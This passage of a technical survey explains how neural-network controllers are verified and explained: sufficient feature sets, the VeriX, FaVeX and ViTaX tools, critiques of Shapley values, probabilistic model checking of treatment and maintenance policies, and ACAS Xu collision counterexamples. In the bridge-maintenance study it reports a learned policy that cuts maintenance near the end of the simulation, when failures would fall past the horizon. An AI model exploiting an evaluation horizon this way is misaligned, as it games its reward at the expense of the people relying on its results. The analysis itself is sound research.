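To test an attribution, an engineer can fix its k highest-ranked features, let the rest vary, and use the verifier to check whether the decision can change. If it can't, the k features are sufficient. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a binary search finds the smallest sufficient k. For a robot controller with 27 inputs, this takes at most five queries. The engineer can then compare k with the size of a minimal sufficient set. If k is much larger, the ranking has placed features that are not needed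 for the guarantee above some that are.

The set {gap} is not sufficient for controller A's decision to brake. With the gap fixed at 0.1 and the closing speed free to take any value, the verifier finds the counterexample v = 0.3. The Shapley values, computed with the baseline in the middle of the scales, were 1 for the gap and 0 for the closing speed, which seemed to mean that the gap alone determined the decision.

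The attribution was calculated correctly. It compared the current closing speed of 0.7 with a baseline of 0.5, and the command is at least 0.4 for all closing speeds between these values. The gap is sufficient over that range but not over the full scale. Anyone who claims that certain features decided an action should therefore state how far the other features were allowed to vary.

A counterexample can also describe an impossible state, such as two sensors on the same car giving very different speeds. The engineer can exclude such states by adding constraints to D. This makes a sufficient set easier to find, but the guarantee then depends on the constraints being correct.

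### Explaining a whole run

A controller makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the readings it receives next. Bassan and colleagues extended sufficient sets to runs of k steps, where the explanation is a list of feature sets E₁, …, E_k, one for each step. The list is sufficient, in a closed-loop sense, if the controller takes the same k actions in every run that obeys the system's rules for moving between states and matches the original run on each step's features.

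Explaining each step separately and combining the results gives a sufficient list of features, since every action has its own guarantee, but the list could contain many unnecessary ones. In one of the researchers' examples, a two-step run depends on an input whose value carries over from the first step to the second. Separate explanations include that input twice, but once is enough because fixing it in the first step also fixes it in the second.

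They tested their methods on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Its eight inputs are its own coordinates, the target's coordinates and four readings of how close the nearest obstacle is in each direction. TurtleBot is a wheeled robot with nine inputs: seven distance readings from a laser scanner, and the angle and distance to the target. The networks had two hidden layers, with 8 nodes each for GridWorld and 32 for TurtleBot. The researchers recorded 100 runs per task and also explained the first part of each run at every possible length, which gave 931 GridWorld runs and 647 TurtleBot runs. The time limit was three hours per step.

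The simplest method that takes the transitions into account joins k copies of the network and explains them all at once, which makes the queries very large. A faster method works forwards through the run. It reduces the set of features for the first step while every later state stays fixed, then does the same for each later step in turn. When it reaches step i, it has already guaranteed the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network and the transition rules up to that step.

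To find minimum sets, the researchers worked backwards, looking for contrastive sets in a single step and then checking whether the earlier steps allowed those features to change. Sometimes a change was possible on its own, sometimes it also required changes in earlier steps, and sometimes the transition rules excluded it. They then computed the smallest set that included at least one feature from every remaining contrastive set.

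| Goal and method | GridWorld: average size | GridWorld: time, solved | TurtleBot: average size | TurtleBot: time, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, whole run at once | 33 | 304 s, 98% | 6 | 1,084 s, 91.2% |
| Minimal, steps separately | 34 | 1 s, 99.9% | 24 | 1 s, 100% |
| Minimal, forwards | 18 | 1 s, 99.7% | 6 | 764 s, 97.1% |
| Minimum, whole run at once | 14 | 405 s, 29.8% | 6 | 2,228 s, 27.1% |
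| Minimum, steps separately | 35 | 4 s, 98.3% | 17 | 77 s, 100% |
| Minimum, forwards | 7 | 1,396 s, 17.9% | 6 | 637 s, 28.8% |
| Minimum, backwards | 7 | 39 s, 99.7% | 5 | 267 s, 96.8% |

The sizes are totals for a whole run, and the averages include only the runs that each method solved, so the rows with low percentages cover a different and probably easier group of runs. On GridWorld, the forward method needed 18 features on average, compared with 34 when the steps were explained separately. Taking the transitions into account added little time on GridWorld, but on TurtleBot it raised the average time from 1 second to 764 seconds. The whole-run method also guarantees a minimal set, yet it averaged 33 features on GridWorld, which shows how much the size of a minimal set can depend on the order of the search.

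In one GridWorld run of eight steps, the controller received 64 readings, and five of them were enough to guarantee the whole path. These were some of the location readings in the first step and a single reading in the sixth. At least 27 of the 32 obstacle readings could therefore have taken any values the transition rules allowed without changing the agent's path. Bassan and colleagues present this as a meaningful insight into the agent's behaviour. A safety assessor might also find it worrying, since it suggests that the agent was following a learned route and making little use of the obstacle readings.

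The researchers also tested sets chosen by LIME and SHAP. For each run, they had each method select as many features as the minimum set contained, then checked whether those features were sufficient. For single steps, LIME's selection was sufficient in 15 per cent of GridWorld cases and 20 per cent of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's in 2 and 23 per cent. For runs of two or more steps, neither method's selection was sufficient in more than 2.1 per cent of cases on either task.

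This is a demanding test, because a selection of that size passes only if it is a minimum set. A ranking with one unnecessary feature near the top would fail, even if adding one more feature would have made the selection sufficient. The results are good evidence against treating the top few features as a guarantee, but they don't show how far the rankings were from a sufficient set. Increasing k until the test succeeds would measure that distance. The verifier also lets the free features take any value the rules allow, while SHAP averages over a chosen background, so even a selection based on exact SHAP values could fail.

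### Explaining decisions based on camera images

A camera image has hundreds or thousands of features, and the greedy algorithm needs a query for each. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name for inputs of this size. The tool uses the greedy algorithm with a limit ε on how far each free pixel can change. For networks that output a number, it also requires the output to stay within a tolerance δ of its original value.

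VeriX tries to produce small sets by freeing the least sensitive pixels first. To measure sensitivity, it replaces one pixel at a time and records the change in the output. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, this order gave sufficient sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. So even if an attribution's top features are not sufficient, it can still guide the search for a set that the verifier proves sufficient.

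If the verifier returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the pixel fixed. The final set is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. With a faster verifier that often returned "unknown", the average set for the digits grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the average time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. For each pixel kept because of a counterexample, the verifier also provides an image that changes the decision, so an engineer can see why that pixel matters.

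Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network for taxiing aircraft. A camera on the right wing takes 27-by-54-pixel images of the taxiway, and the network uses them to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline so that a controller can correct its position. With ε at 5 per cent, the sufficient sets covered much of the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. They also included part of the empty area at the bottom of some images. The researchers explain that the network's estimate has to depend on where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present.

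Their conclusion about safety goes further than the proof. They suggest that modest changes, such as weather-related changes in brightness, will not compromise taxiing. But the guarantee holds only while the pixels in the sufficient set keep their exact values, and a change in brightness would alter those pixels too. To cover such a change, the verifier would have to let all the pixels vary at once, or use a model of how brightness affects the image. Even then, the result would concern only the position estimate, not the path of the aircraft.

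The sufficient set also depends on the choice of ε. For one image of the digit 0, every pixel could change by 1 per cent without affecting the decision, so the empty set was sufficient. At larger values of ε, many pixels in the same image had to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues recommend showing how the set changes with ε, which is more informative than presenting a single set.

### Faster searches and larger networks

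Later tools make each query faster or use fewer queries. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) first test a set on a smaller network, which they build by merging nodes that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that contains the original network's output, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the test fails, they try a slightly larger network. They also found that most sets chosen by heuristic explanation methods were not sufficient, in line with the GridWorld and TurtleBot results.

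FaVeX, a tool by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, speeds up the greedy algorithm in three ways:

- It tests many features together and halves the group when a test fails. Once a test on a single feature fails, it switches to testing the remaining features one at a time.
- It reuses the way the verifier divided up the previous query, since consecutive queries are nearly the same.
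- It searches for a counterexample close to the most promising input from the previous search, changing only the newly freed features.

For image classifiers with 100 ReLU nodes, FaVeX took 14 to 48 seconds per image on average. With the same verifier, a method that only halved groups of features took 146 to 477 seconds. The largest speed-up was about 16 times. De Palma and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but they expect similar behaviour on other kinds of data. For a controller with a few inputs, the number of features is rarely the problem, so reusing work from earlier verifier calls would probably help more than testing features in groups.

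For networks with about 230,000 ReLU nodes, the verifier often ran out of time. Under the usual definition, the tool keeps a feature fixed if the verifier times out while checking it. The average explanation for a digit then had 452 pixels and took about four hours to compute. The verifier found no counterexamples, so there was no evidence that any of these pixels was needed.

De Palma and colleagues therefore proposed a definition that separates the features into three groups. A feature is invariant if the verifier proves that the decision stays the same, counterfactual if it finds a counterexample, and unknown if it does neither. FaVeX frees the unknown features along with the invariant ones in later queries, which gives the verifier more features to vary when it searches for a counterexample. On the same digits, FaVeX found counterexamples for an average of 207 pixels, left 249 unknown,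 and took about 74 minutes per image, but these averages come from only three images.

The counterfactual and unknown features together form a sufficient set, but a counterfactual feature may not be needed, because its counterexample may depend on changes to unknown features that the sufficient set holds fixed. In a worked example with nine features, the eighth counts as counterfactual even though the verifier can prove that freeing it with the invariant features is harmless. An engineer can check whether a particular feature is needed by repeating the query with only that feature and the invariant ones free.

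### Guarding against one dangerous alternative

A sufficient set rules out every other decision, but some mistakes are more serious than others. Confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h speed limit sign, for example, is more dangerous than confusing it with a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduced ViTaX, which lets the user name the alternative that matters most.

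ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score of the named alternative. It then uses binary search to find the largest set of top-ranked features that can all change by up to ε without making the alternative score as high as the current decision. This takes about ten queries for an image with 784 pixels, while the greedy algorithm needs one per pixel.

ViTaX proves what happens when the features in its set change and all the others stay fixed. This is the reverse of a sufficient set, whose features stay fixed while the others change. The guarantee also covers only the named alternative, so the controller might still switch to a different wrong decision.

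This makes comparisons of set size misleading. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues report an average of 31 features for ViTaX and 765 for VeriX, and describe the smaller sets as more focused. But a small sufficient set is a strong result because it leaves many features free to change. A small ViTaX set allows only a few features to change, so its guarantee is weak. ViTaX also takes less time, 47 seconds against 1,536 for VeriX, but it solves an easier problem.

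Wang and colleagues also ran a test showing why the two kinds of set are not interchangeable. They fixed the features in each set and replaced the rest with features from images of the alternative class. On traffic signs, the network switched to the alternative in 30 per cent of trials with the ViTaX sets and 7 per cent with the VeriX sets. VeriX guarantees its result only for small changes to the free features, so the switches with its sets in this harsher test do not contradict VeriX's proofs.

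Wang and colleagues also applied ViTaX to the aircraft taxiing images. For small shifts in the network's output, the highlighted features were mostly the white lines near the centre, while for larger shifts they were further ahead. The paper gives only example images and no measurements for this task, so it shows that the method can handle a network with a numerical output, but not how well it works. The idea would suit a controller with one especially dangerous action, such as turning towards an intruder.

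### Relevant features with a Shapley value of zero

The tests on LIME and SHAP do not show whether their failures came from poor estimates of the scores or from the scores themselves. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. They constructed classifiers in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value.

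A function of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, can show the problem. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −2 if x₂ = 0 and 2 if x₂ = 1. All four input combinations are equally likely, and the state to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output. Fixing only x₂ at 1 does not, because the output is 2 when x₁ = 0. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

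The Shapley calculation uses the average output for each set of known features. The last column of the table gives the share of matching inputs whose output is also 1.

| Known features | Average output | Share with the same output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

From the average outputs, the scores are

φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1.5)] = 0
φ₂ = ½ [(1.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5.

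The relevant feature scores zero, and all of the attribution goes to the irrelevant one. The scores contain no sampling error, and because the inputs are independent, the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same result. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that people who rely on such scores to decide which features matter can make serious mistakes.

Shapley values can be defended as measuring something different from logical relevance. They divide the difference between the average output of 0.5 and the current output of 1 among the features. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output because it rules out −2. x₂ is logically irrelevant in the sense that it is not needed to guarantee the current output, but the function still depends on it, as its nonzero score correctly shows. The score for x₁ is zero because contributions of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel.

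Relevance also has weaknesses. It depends on the worst case, so a feature counts as relevant even if it matters only in one extremely rare state. It also doesn't measure the size of a feature's effect, so an engineer who wants to know which sensor moves the braking command most would learn little if every sensor is relevant. Average contributions, however, are the wrong measure for finding which sensors can fail without changing the action.

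The choice of output accounts for part of the disagreement. If −2, 1 and 2 are braking commands, their sizes matter and it makes sense to average them. If they are only labels for three different actions, renumbering the actions would change the scores. Using the last column of the table instead gives

φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
φ₂ = ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.

The relevant feature now gets all of the attribution. For a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, this is the same as attributing the probability of the chosen action, which Beechey and colleagues recommend.

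Huang and Marques-Silva's group later took a similar view in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), which traces the failures to the function that assigns a value to each set of known features, rather than to Shapley's rule for dividing the credit. The paper proposes several replacement functions, some of which provably avoid the problems.

Explaining whether the decision stays the same does not always solve the problem. Suppose the output is 1 everywhere except at (0, 1), where it is 2. At (1, 1), {x₁} is again the only minimal sufficient set. The share of inputs with the same output is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when x₁ is known and 0.5 when only x₂ is known. x₂ is irrelevant, but its score is ½ [(0.5 − 0.75) + (1 − 1)] = −0.125.

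A stricter value function removes this error. Let val(C) be 1 if the set C is sufficient and 0 if it is not. If adding feature i turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, some minimal sufficient set must contain i. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes the value and scores 0. A relevant feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set that becomes insufficient without it, so it makes at least one positive contribution. Adding a feature cannot make a sufficient set insufficient, so no negative contribution can cancel the positive one. In both examples, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

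These scores require a verifier query for each set of features, so one ACAS Xu state takes 32 queries. They also ignore the size of the controller's output. For controller A over the full range of inputs, both features score 0.5 whether the car brakes gently or hard. Within the specification's region, both score zero because the empty set is sufficient.

For a controller that is monotone in every feature, ordinary baseline Shapley values can give the same scores without querying the verifier. The engineer has to explain the decision to brake rather than the size of the command, and choose a baseline with a gap no smaller than the current one and a closing speed no higher. When the features in C are fixed, the command is then lowest in the box between the input and the baseline when all other features take their baseline values. The Shapley calculation already evaluates that state, and if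 the car brakes there, C is sufficient throughout the box. This is why controller A's scores of 1 for the gap and 0 for the closing speed were correct for closing speeds between 0.5 and 0.7. Controller B brakes less at very high closing speeds, so its lowest command may lie elsewhere in the box, and the engineer would need the verifier again.

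## Measuring which inputs a verified closed-loop property depends on

To measure how much the risk of a crash depends on each sensor, an engineer can remove an input from the network, verify a closed-loop property again and record how the probability of a safe outcome changes. This gives an attribution for the property, which attributions of the braking command do not provide because they explain only a single action.

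### Removing an input and verifying again

The method requires a model of the system called a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state after each action. Once a policy chooses all the actions, only chance determines the next state, and the model becomes a Markov chain. Engineers write the property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for events over time and their probabilities. In PCTL, ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". The query

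P=?(◇ collision)

asks for the probability of ever reaching a collision, and P=?(¬skid U stopped) asks for the probability that the car stops without skidding first. A probabilistic model checker computes these numbers from the chain instead of estimating them from simulated runs.

The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on the initial state, and add every state that could follow its action, with the probability of each. Repeat for each new state until no more appear.
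2. Model-check the property on this chain and record the probability.
3. Set all the weights that lead from one input into the first layer to zero.
4. Build the chain again, because the altered network may choose different actions and reach different states, and model-check the same property.
5. Record the difference, restore the weights and move on to the next input.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name, built around the model checker Storm, for the first two steps. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) added the removal of inputs and called the whole method VERINTER, for "verify and interpret".

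Controller A shows how to read the results. Suppose the car starts with a gap of 0.6 and a closing speed of 0.6, and the gap shrinks by 0.2 at each step. Each attempt to brake has a 0.9 probability of stopping the gap from shrinking further. The car collides if the gap reaches zero. Controller A does not brake until the gap is 0.2, so it gets one attempt.

| Network | Command at closing speed 0.6 | Attempts to brake | P=?(◇ collision) |
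|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0, then 0.2, then 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Closing speed removed | Always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap removed | Always 0.6 | 3 | 0.001 |

As in any deletion test, the result depends on the value that replaces the removed input. Removing the closing speed makes a collision certain, but removing the gap makes the car safer, because setting the gap's weights to zero has the same effect as always feeding the network a gap of zero. A gap of zero means the car is touching the one in front, so the altered controller brakes whenever it can. If the engineer fed it the open-road gap of 1 instead, it would never brake, and the probability of a collision would be 1.

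COOL-MC avoids choosing a replacement value for the hidden input. Its feature abstraction allows any action that the policy would take for some value of that input, and the model checker then finds the best and worst outcomes. For controller A with the gap hidden, the probability of a collision lies between 0.001 and 1. This range correctly shows that safety can depend entirely on the gap reading.

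Gross and Spieker tested VERINTER in five simulated environments. In one, where an agent moves around a grid and has to avoid two obstacles, the trained policy avoided a collision over 100 steps with probability 0.68. Removing the input named x reduced this to 0.25. In a taxi environment, removing one coordinate of the passenger's location left the probability of completing two jobs at 1. Another input may supply the same information as the removed one, so an unchanged probability does not justify Gross and Spieker's conclusion that the feature does not influence the property.

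An input can also matter for one property and not for another. In *COOL-MC*, a case study on ordering blood platelets, Gross (2026) verified a policy whose inputs include the number of units at each remaining shelf life. Within 200 steps, the policy ran out of platelets with probability 0.029 and filled the store with probability 0.0105. Removing the count of the freshest units from the inputs raised the probability of running out more than elevenfold, to about 0.33, but slightly lowered the probability of a full store. Removing the count of the oldest units lowered the probability of running out and raised the probability of a full store by 37 per cent.

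Gross concludes that the policy relies on information about fresh stock to prevent shortages. The direction of the change is odd, though, because the altered network always receives a count of zero fresh units, and a sensible policy would respond by ordering more. The network may respond erratically to unfamiliar inputs, but the simulator could also be responsible. In *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a related study of bridge maintenance, the simulator replaces any unavailable action with the first one on the list. If the platelet simulator does the same, it replaces any order that exceeds storage capacity with an order for zero units.

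### A treatment policy with the best possible survival

The most detailed use of the method is in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026). Gross analysed a policy that chooses drug doses for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built the model in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) from the records of about 17,000 patients, as a test problem for learning algorithms. They divided each hospital stay into four-hour blocks and grouped similar patient conditions into clusters, which gave 716 states. Gross added a starting state from which patients enter the model in the same proportions as in the records, for a total of 717. The network receives 47 features rather than the state's number. These features are the cluster's average values for measurements such as age, blood pressure, blood chemistry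 and recent treatment. The 25 actions combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

This model is small enough to check for every possible policy. Gross found that the highest achievable probability of survival is 0.8751 and the lowest is 0.633. The probability of surviving without passing through a state with severe organ failure is at most 0.4667 under any policy. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the doctors' decisions and random decisions both lead to survival with probability 0.78 in the model. Random treatment does so well because the model permits only treatments that doctors gave more than 20 times in the same state, and replaces any other choice with a random permitted one.

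The model checker also produced an optimal policy. Gross trained a network with four layers of 512 nodes to imitate it, then continued with reinforcement learning for 25,000 episodes. During reinforcement learning, a shield checked each action before it took effect and replaced any that was not optimal. The finished network had a verified survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible.

Gross then removed each feature in turn and verified survival again. Removing `input_4hourly`, the total fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, caused the largest drop in survival. A permutation test, which counted how often shuffling a feature changed the chosen action, ranked the same feature first in 93.4 per cent of states.

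Gross interprets these results as a sign that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Recent doses and the patient's condition are correlated in the model because both come from the same records. A policy that relies on the last dose could therefore work well in the model but fail in a hospital where doctors dose differently. Ordinary evaluation would not reveal this problem, since the policy already achieves the best possible survival.

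### Is it a dosing habit?

Both tests show that the network's choices depend on the previous dose, but not how they depend on it. If the network tended to continue the last dose, it would give more fluid after a high dose and less after a low one, and neither test measures this. Using the previous dose is not a fault in itself, since the amount of fluid a patient has just received is relevant to how much to give next.

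The training method suggests another explanation for the network's dependence on the previous dose. The optimal policy lists one action for each numbered state and does not use the 47 features. The network had to reproduce this list from the features, and each state always has the same 47 values. Any feature that differs between states can therefore help the network recognise the state. The network could depend heavily on the previous dose because it helps identify the state, without following any rule about doses.

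The network's survival probability matches the optimum to four decimal places, which is also evidence against the network simply repeating the last dose. To match the optimum that closely, it has to choose an optimal or nearly optimal action in almost every state that affects the outcome. Repeating the last dose would achieve this only if the best treatment in the model happened to match the last dose, in which case the network would have correctly learned a feature of the model.

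The usual problem of unfamiliar inputs is especially serious here because the network was trained only on the fixed feature values of the model's states, so almost any altered input is new to it. The features are also normalised, so zero may represent a typical dose rather than no fluid. Removal and permutation both produce unfamiliar inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

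The concern about generalisation remains despite these objections. A network that identifies states by their exact values might be even less reliable than one with a dosing habit, because a real patient's readings will rarely equal a cluster's averages.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The bridge maintenance study is a good example of a better test. Gross trained a policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget. The probability that a bridge failed was 0.0355. To find out whether the policy neglected maintenance towards the end, Gross always gave the network a year from the last four, whatever the true year, while the simulated bridges aged as before. The probability of failure rose to 0.07535. The network had received all these years as inputs during training, and the test checked for an effect in a specific direction. Gross concluded that the policy had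 learned to save money on maintenance near the end, when the simulation would stop before the consequences appeared.

The equivalent test for the sepsis policy would feed the network low, medium and high values of the previous dose, all taken from the model, and leave the other 46 features unchanged. If the network tends to repeat the previous dose, the dose it recommends should rise with the false value in most states. If it uses the previous dose to recognise states, its recommendations should not change in a consistent direction. Verifying survival for each false value would show how much the error reduces survival.

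This experiment could identify a habit, but not whether the policy works for other patients. That requires data in which doses relate to patients' conditions differently, for example from a hospital with other treatment practices. Researchers could build a second model from these data, verify the same network on it and compare the result with the best survival possible in that model. They should also test a network trained without `input_4hourly`. If it lost much less than the original network when moved to the second model, dependence on the previous dose would be the likely cause. If both lost about the same, the cause would be something else. Retraining without the feature and verifying on the original model would show little, because the other 46 features probably still identify each state.

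The bridge study also shows that a property may not depend on precise readings of a feature with a high attribution score. The condition of bridge 1 had the largest average gradient of the three bridge conditions. When Gross replaced its ten possible ratings with three, the probability of failure only changed from 0.03547 to 0.03542. The network still received a rough rating, so this result does not show that it could do without the feature.

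### Putting explanations into temporal queries

An average over all states can hide a problem that occurs only in dangerous ones. Gross and Spieker (2025) addressed this in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations* by running a permutation test in each state of the Markov chain and labeling the state with the top-ranked feature. The model checker can then answer queries that combine these labels with ordinary facts about the state.

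For the platelet policy, for example, the query

P=?(◇ (friday ∧ ¬imp_d))

asks for the probability of reaching a Friday on which the day of the week, d, is not the top-ranked feature. Friday matters because the blood bank cannot order at weekends. Other queries ask how long it takes to reach a label. On average, the platelet policy took about 21 steps to reach a state in which the number of units with three days left ranked first.

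For the sepsis policy, Gross computed P=?(◇ imp_input_4hourly) and obtained 1.0, so every patient eventually reaches a state in which the previous dose ranks first. That adds little to the earlier finding, because 93.4 per cent of the states have this label and a run could hardly avoid them all. It would be more useful to compute

P=?(◇ (low_blood_pressure ∧ imp_input_4hourly))

and compare it with the probability of reaching low blood pressure at all. If the two were nearly equal, the previous dose would dominate even when the patient's condition called for attention.

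The model checker computes the exact probability of reaching a label, but the label is only as reliable as the permutation test. The label also records only the top-ranked feature, so a feature gets the same label whether it ranks first narrowly or by a wide margin.

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, first use a model checker to collect the states relevant to a property, then study which of the network's nodes tend to be active together in those states. They use these patterns to rank the features by their importance to that part of the policy's behaviour.

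### Using interpretation during training

An engineer who finds an unwanted dependence will usually want to retrain the controller. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, built a system called Reintrainer that uses verification and a sensitivity measure during training. It repeats three stages:

1. It trains the network for a while, with a penalty for each violation of a property.
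2. It verifies the properties. If all of them hold and training has converged, it stops. Otherwise, it searches for the strictest version of the property that does hold. If the output should always be above 0, for example, the verifier may be able to prove only that it is above −5, and after more training that it is above −2.
3. It measures how much the output can change when each feature moves slightly inwards from the edge of the region the property covers. These sensitivities determine the penalties for the next round.

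The penalty grows with the distance of the violating state from the edge of the region. If d_j is this distance for feature j, from 0 at the edge to 1 in the middle, and ρ_j is the feature's sensitivity, the overall distance is usually

Dist = √(Σ_j ρ_j d_j²) / Σ_j ρ_j.

A violation therefore counts for more if it lies deep inside the region along a feature to which the network is sensitive.

Yang and colleagues tested Reintrainer on six standard control tasks. Under one property, a car that has to climb out of a valley must not accelerate to the left while it is moving fast to the right at the bottom. Reintrainer produced networks that satisfied the properties in all six tasks. Ordinary training failed in three of them, and so did Trainify, an earlier system that alternates training with verification.

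Reintrainer's rewards were at least as good as those from ordinary training, but most differences were small. In the valley task, Reintrainer averaged −101.9, compared with −103.8 for ordinary training, and both varied by more than 7 points between episodes. This comparison tests the whole system, so it does not show how much the sensitivities contributed.

The verifier checks the finished network, so the final proof does not depend on the sensitivities being a good explanation, though misleading ones could slow training. Using an attribution to guide training is therefore safer than using it as direct evidence of reliability. For multi-step properties, however, Reintrainer cannot by itself handle systems with random behaviour or an unknown environment, which limits its use for problems like sepsis treatment.

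### What the method requires

COOL-MC works only with discrete states and actions. The decision to brake or not is already discrete, but an engineer would have to divide controller A's gap and closing speed into steps, and the verified probability would apply to this simplified version. The policy must also be memoryless, choosing each action from the current state alone. If the action should depend on the past, the engineer has to add the relevant history to the state as another feature, such as the previous fluid dose in the sepsis model, which increases the number of states.

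The size of the chain also limits this method. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, Gross and colleagues needed about 55 minutes to build and check a million-state chain for a ten-by-ten grid with moving obstacles. Model checking failed for a twelve-by-twelve grid. Each removed input requires a new chain, so testing 47 inputs at 55 minutes each would take about 43 hours.

The method also needs a model with realistic probabilities, which can be hard to obtain. Gross used invented deterioration rates for the bridges. The sepsis model comes from real records, but its results depend on how its developers processed them. One version permitted only treatments that doctors had given more than 20 times in a state. When Choudhary and colleagues built another with a threshold of more than 5, the best possible survival rose from 0.88 to 0.96, probably because the optimal policy relied on rare treatments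 that had happened to turn out well. A model checker would report either number as exact, and the ranking of the inputs could change too.

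## What a verified property leaves unproved

The verified survival probability of the sepsis policy depended on choices researchers made when they built the patient model. Every proof about a controller has conditions like these, which limit how much reliability it can establish, whatever an attribution adds to it. The proof may cover single decisions instead of whole runs, a small part of the input space, or a simplified version of the world, and it may verify the wrong property.

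### Correct advisories and colliding aircraft

Aviation standards normally require engineers to break down a system's safety requirements into a complete specification for each component. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, explain that this rarely works for a neural network because its intended behaviour is usually defined only by a set of examples, which don't specify what it should do for other inputs. The ten ACAS Xu properties specify some of this missing behaviour, but Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time.

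Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether the networks prevent collisions. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

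They worked backwards from the collisions, dividing all the collision states into about 1.27 million small sets and calculating where the aircraft in each set could have been one second earlier. They kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this process until no states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of possible network inputs finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

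The search usually found a path to a collision in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such paths with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system's advice turned it back toward that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

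The collisions are consistent with the proofs by Katz and colleagues. Property 3 applies only when the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and one of the collisions happened at 964. Even where the property applies, it does not specify which way the aircraft should turn.

Random testing would have missed many of these cases. In 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per batch. The aircraft's own speed never exceeded 452 feet per second in these collisions, while the backward search found a collision at 882. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, 150 million simulations produced only about seven collisions.

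Bak and Tran proved safety for speeds of the controlled aircraft between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took about 32 minutes. The proof applies to a controller that rounds its inputs, not to the original, and it checks for collisions only once a second. At these speeds, two aircraft meeting head-on can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than a second, so the proof does not formally exclude a collision between checks.

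Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer later found similar faults in a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), they checked eight of the system's networks, one for each previous advisory, with an intruder in level flight. They looked for advice that could cause a collision in any state where a strategy already known to be safe could still avoid one. They proved that the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and found counterexamples for the other six. In one counterexample, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, and six seconds later the aircraft came dangerously close to the intruder.

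Even the first two networks had counterexamples when the intruder was also climbing or descending. Some of the counterexamples may start from states that the system's earlier advice would have avoided, so their number is a poor guide to how often the system would fail in flight.

### What the gliding-drone proofs cover

A closed-loop proof can still be of little use if it covers too few states. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a centimetre-scale drone modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and has to follow a straight line descending at 45 degrees. Its neural network learned to imitate a conventional controller.

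The researchers wanted to prove that the drone, from any starting state, eventually gets close to the line and stays there. Neither of their tools could prove this alone. Marabou, a network verifier, does not accept the differential equations that describe the drone's flight. CORA, which calculates the states a system can reach, works only over a limited time. The researchers therefore divided the task between them.

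For Marabou, they wrote five open-loop properties. The first four, which they checked over the range of the training data, depend on a distance y* from the line:

| Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Pitch down when more than y* above the line | Proved only for y* of at least 46, or 27 to 30 after special training |
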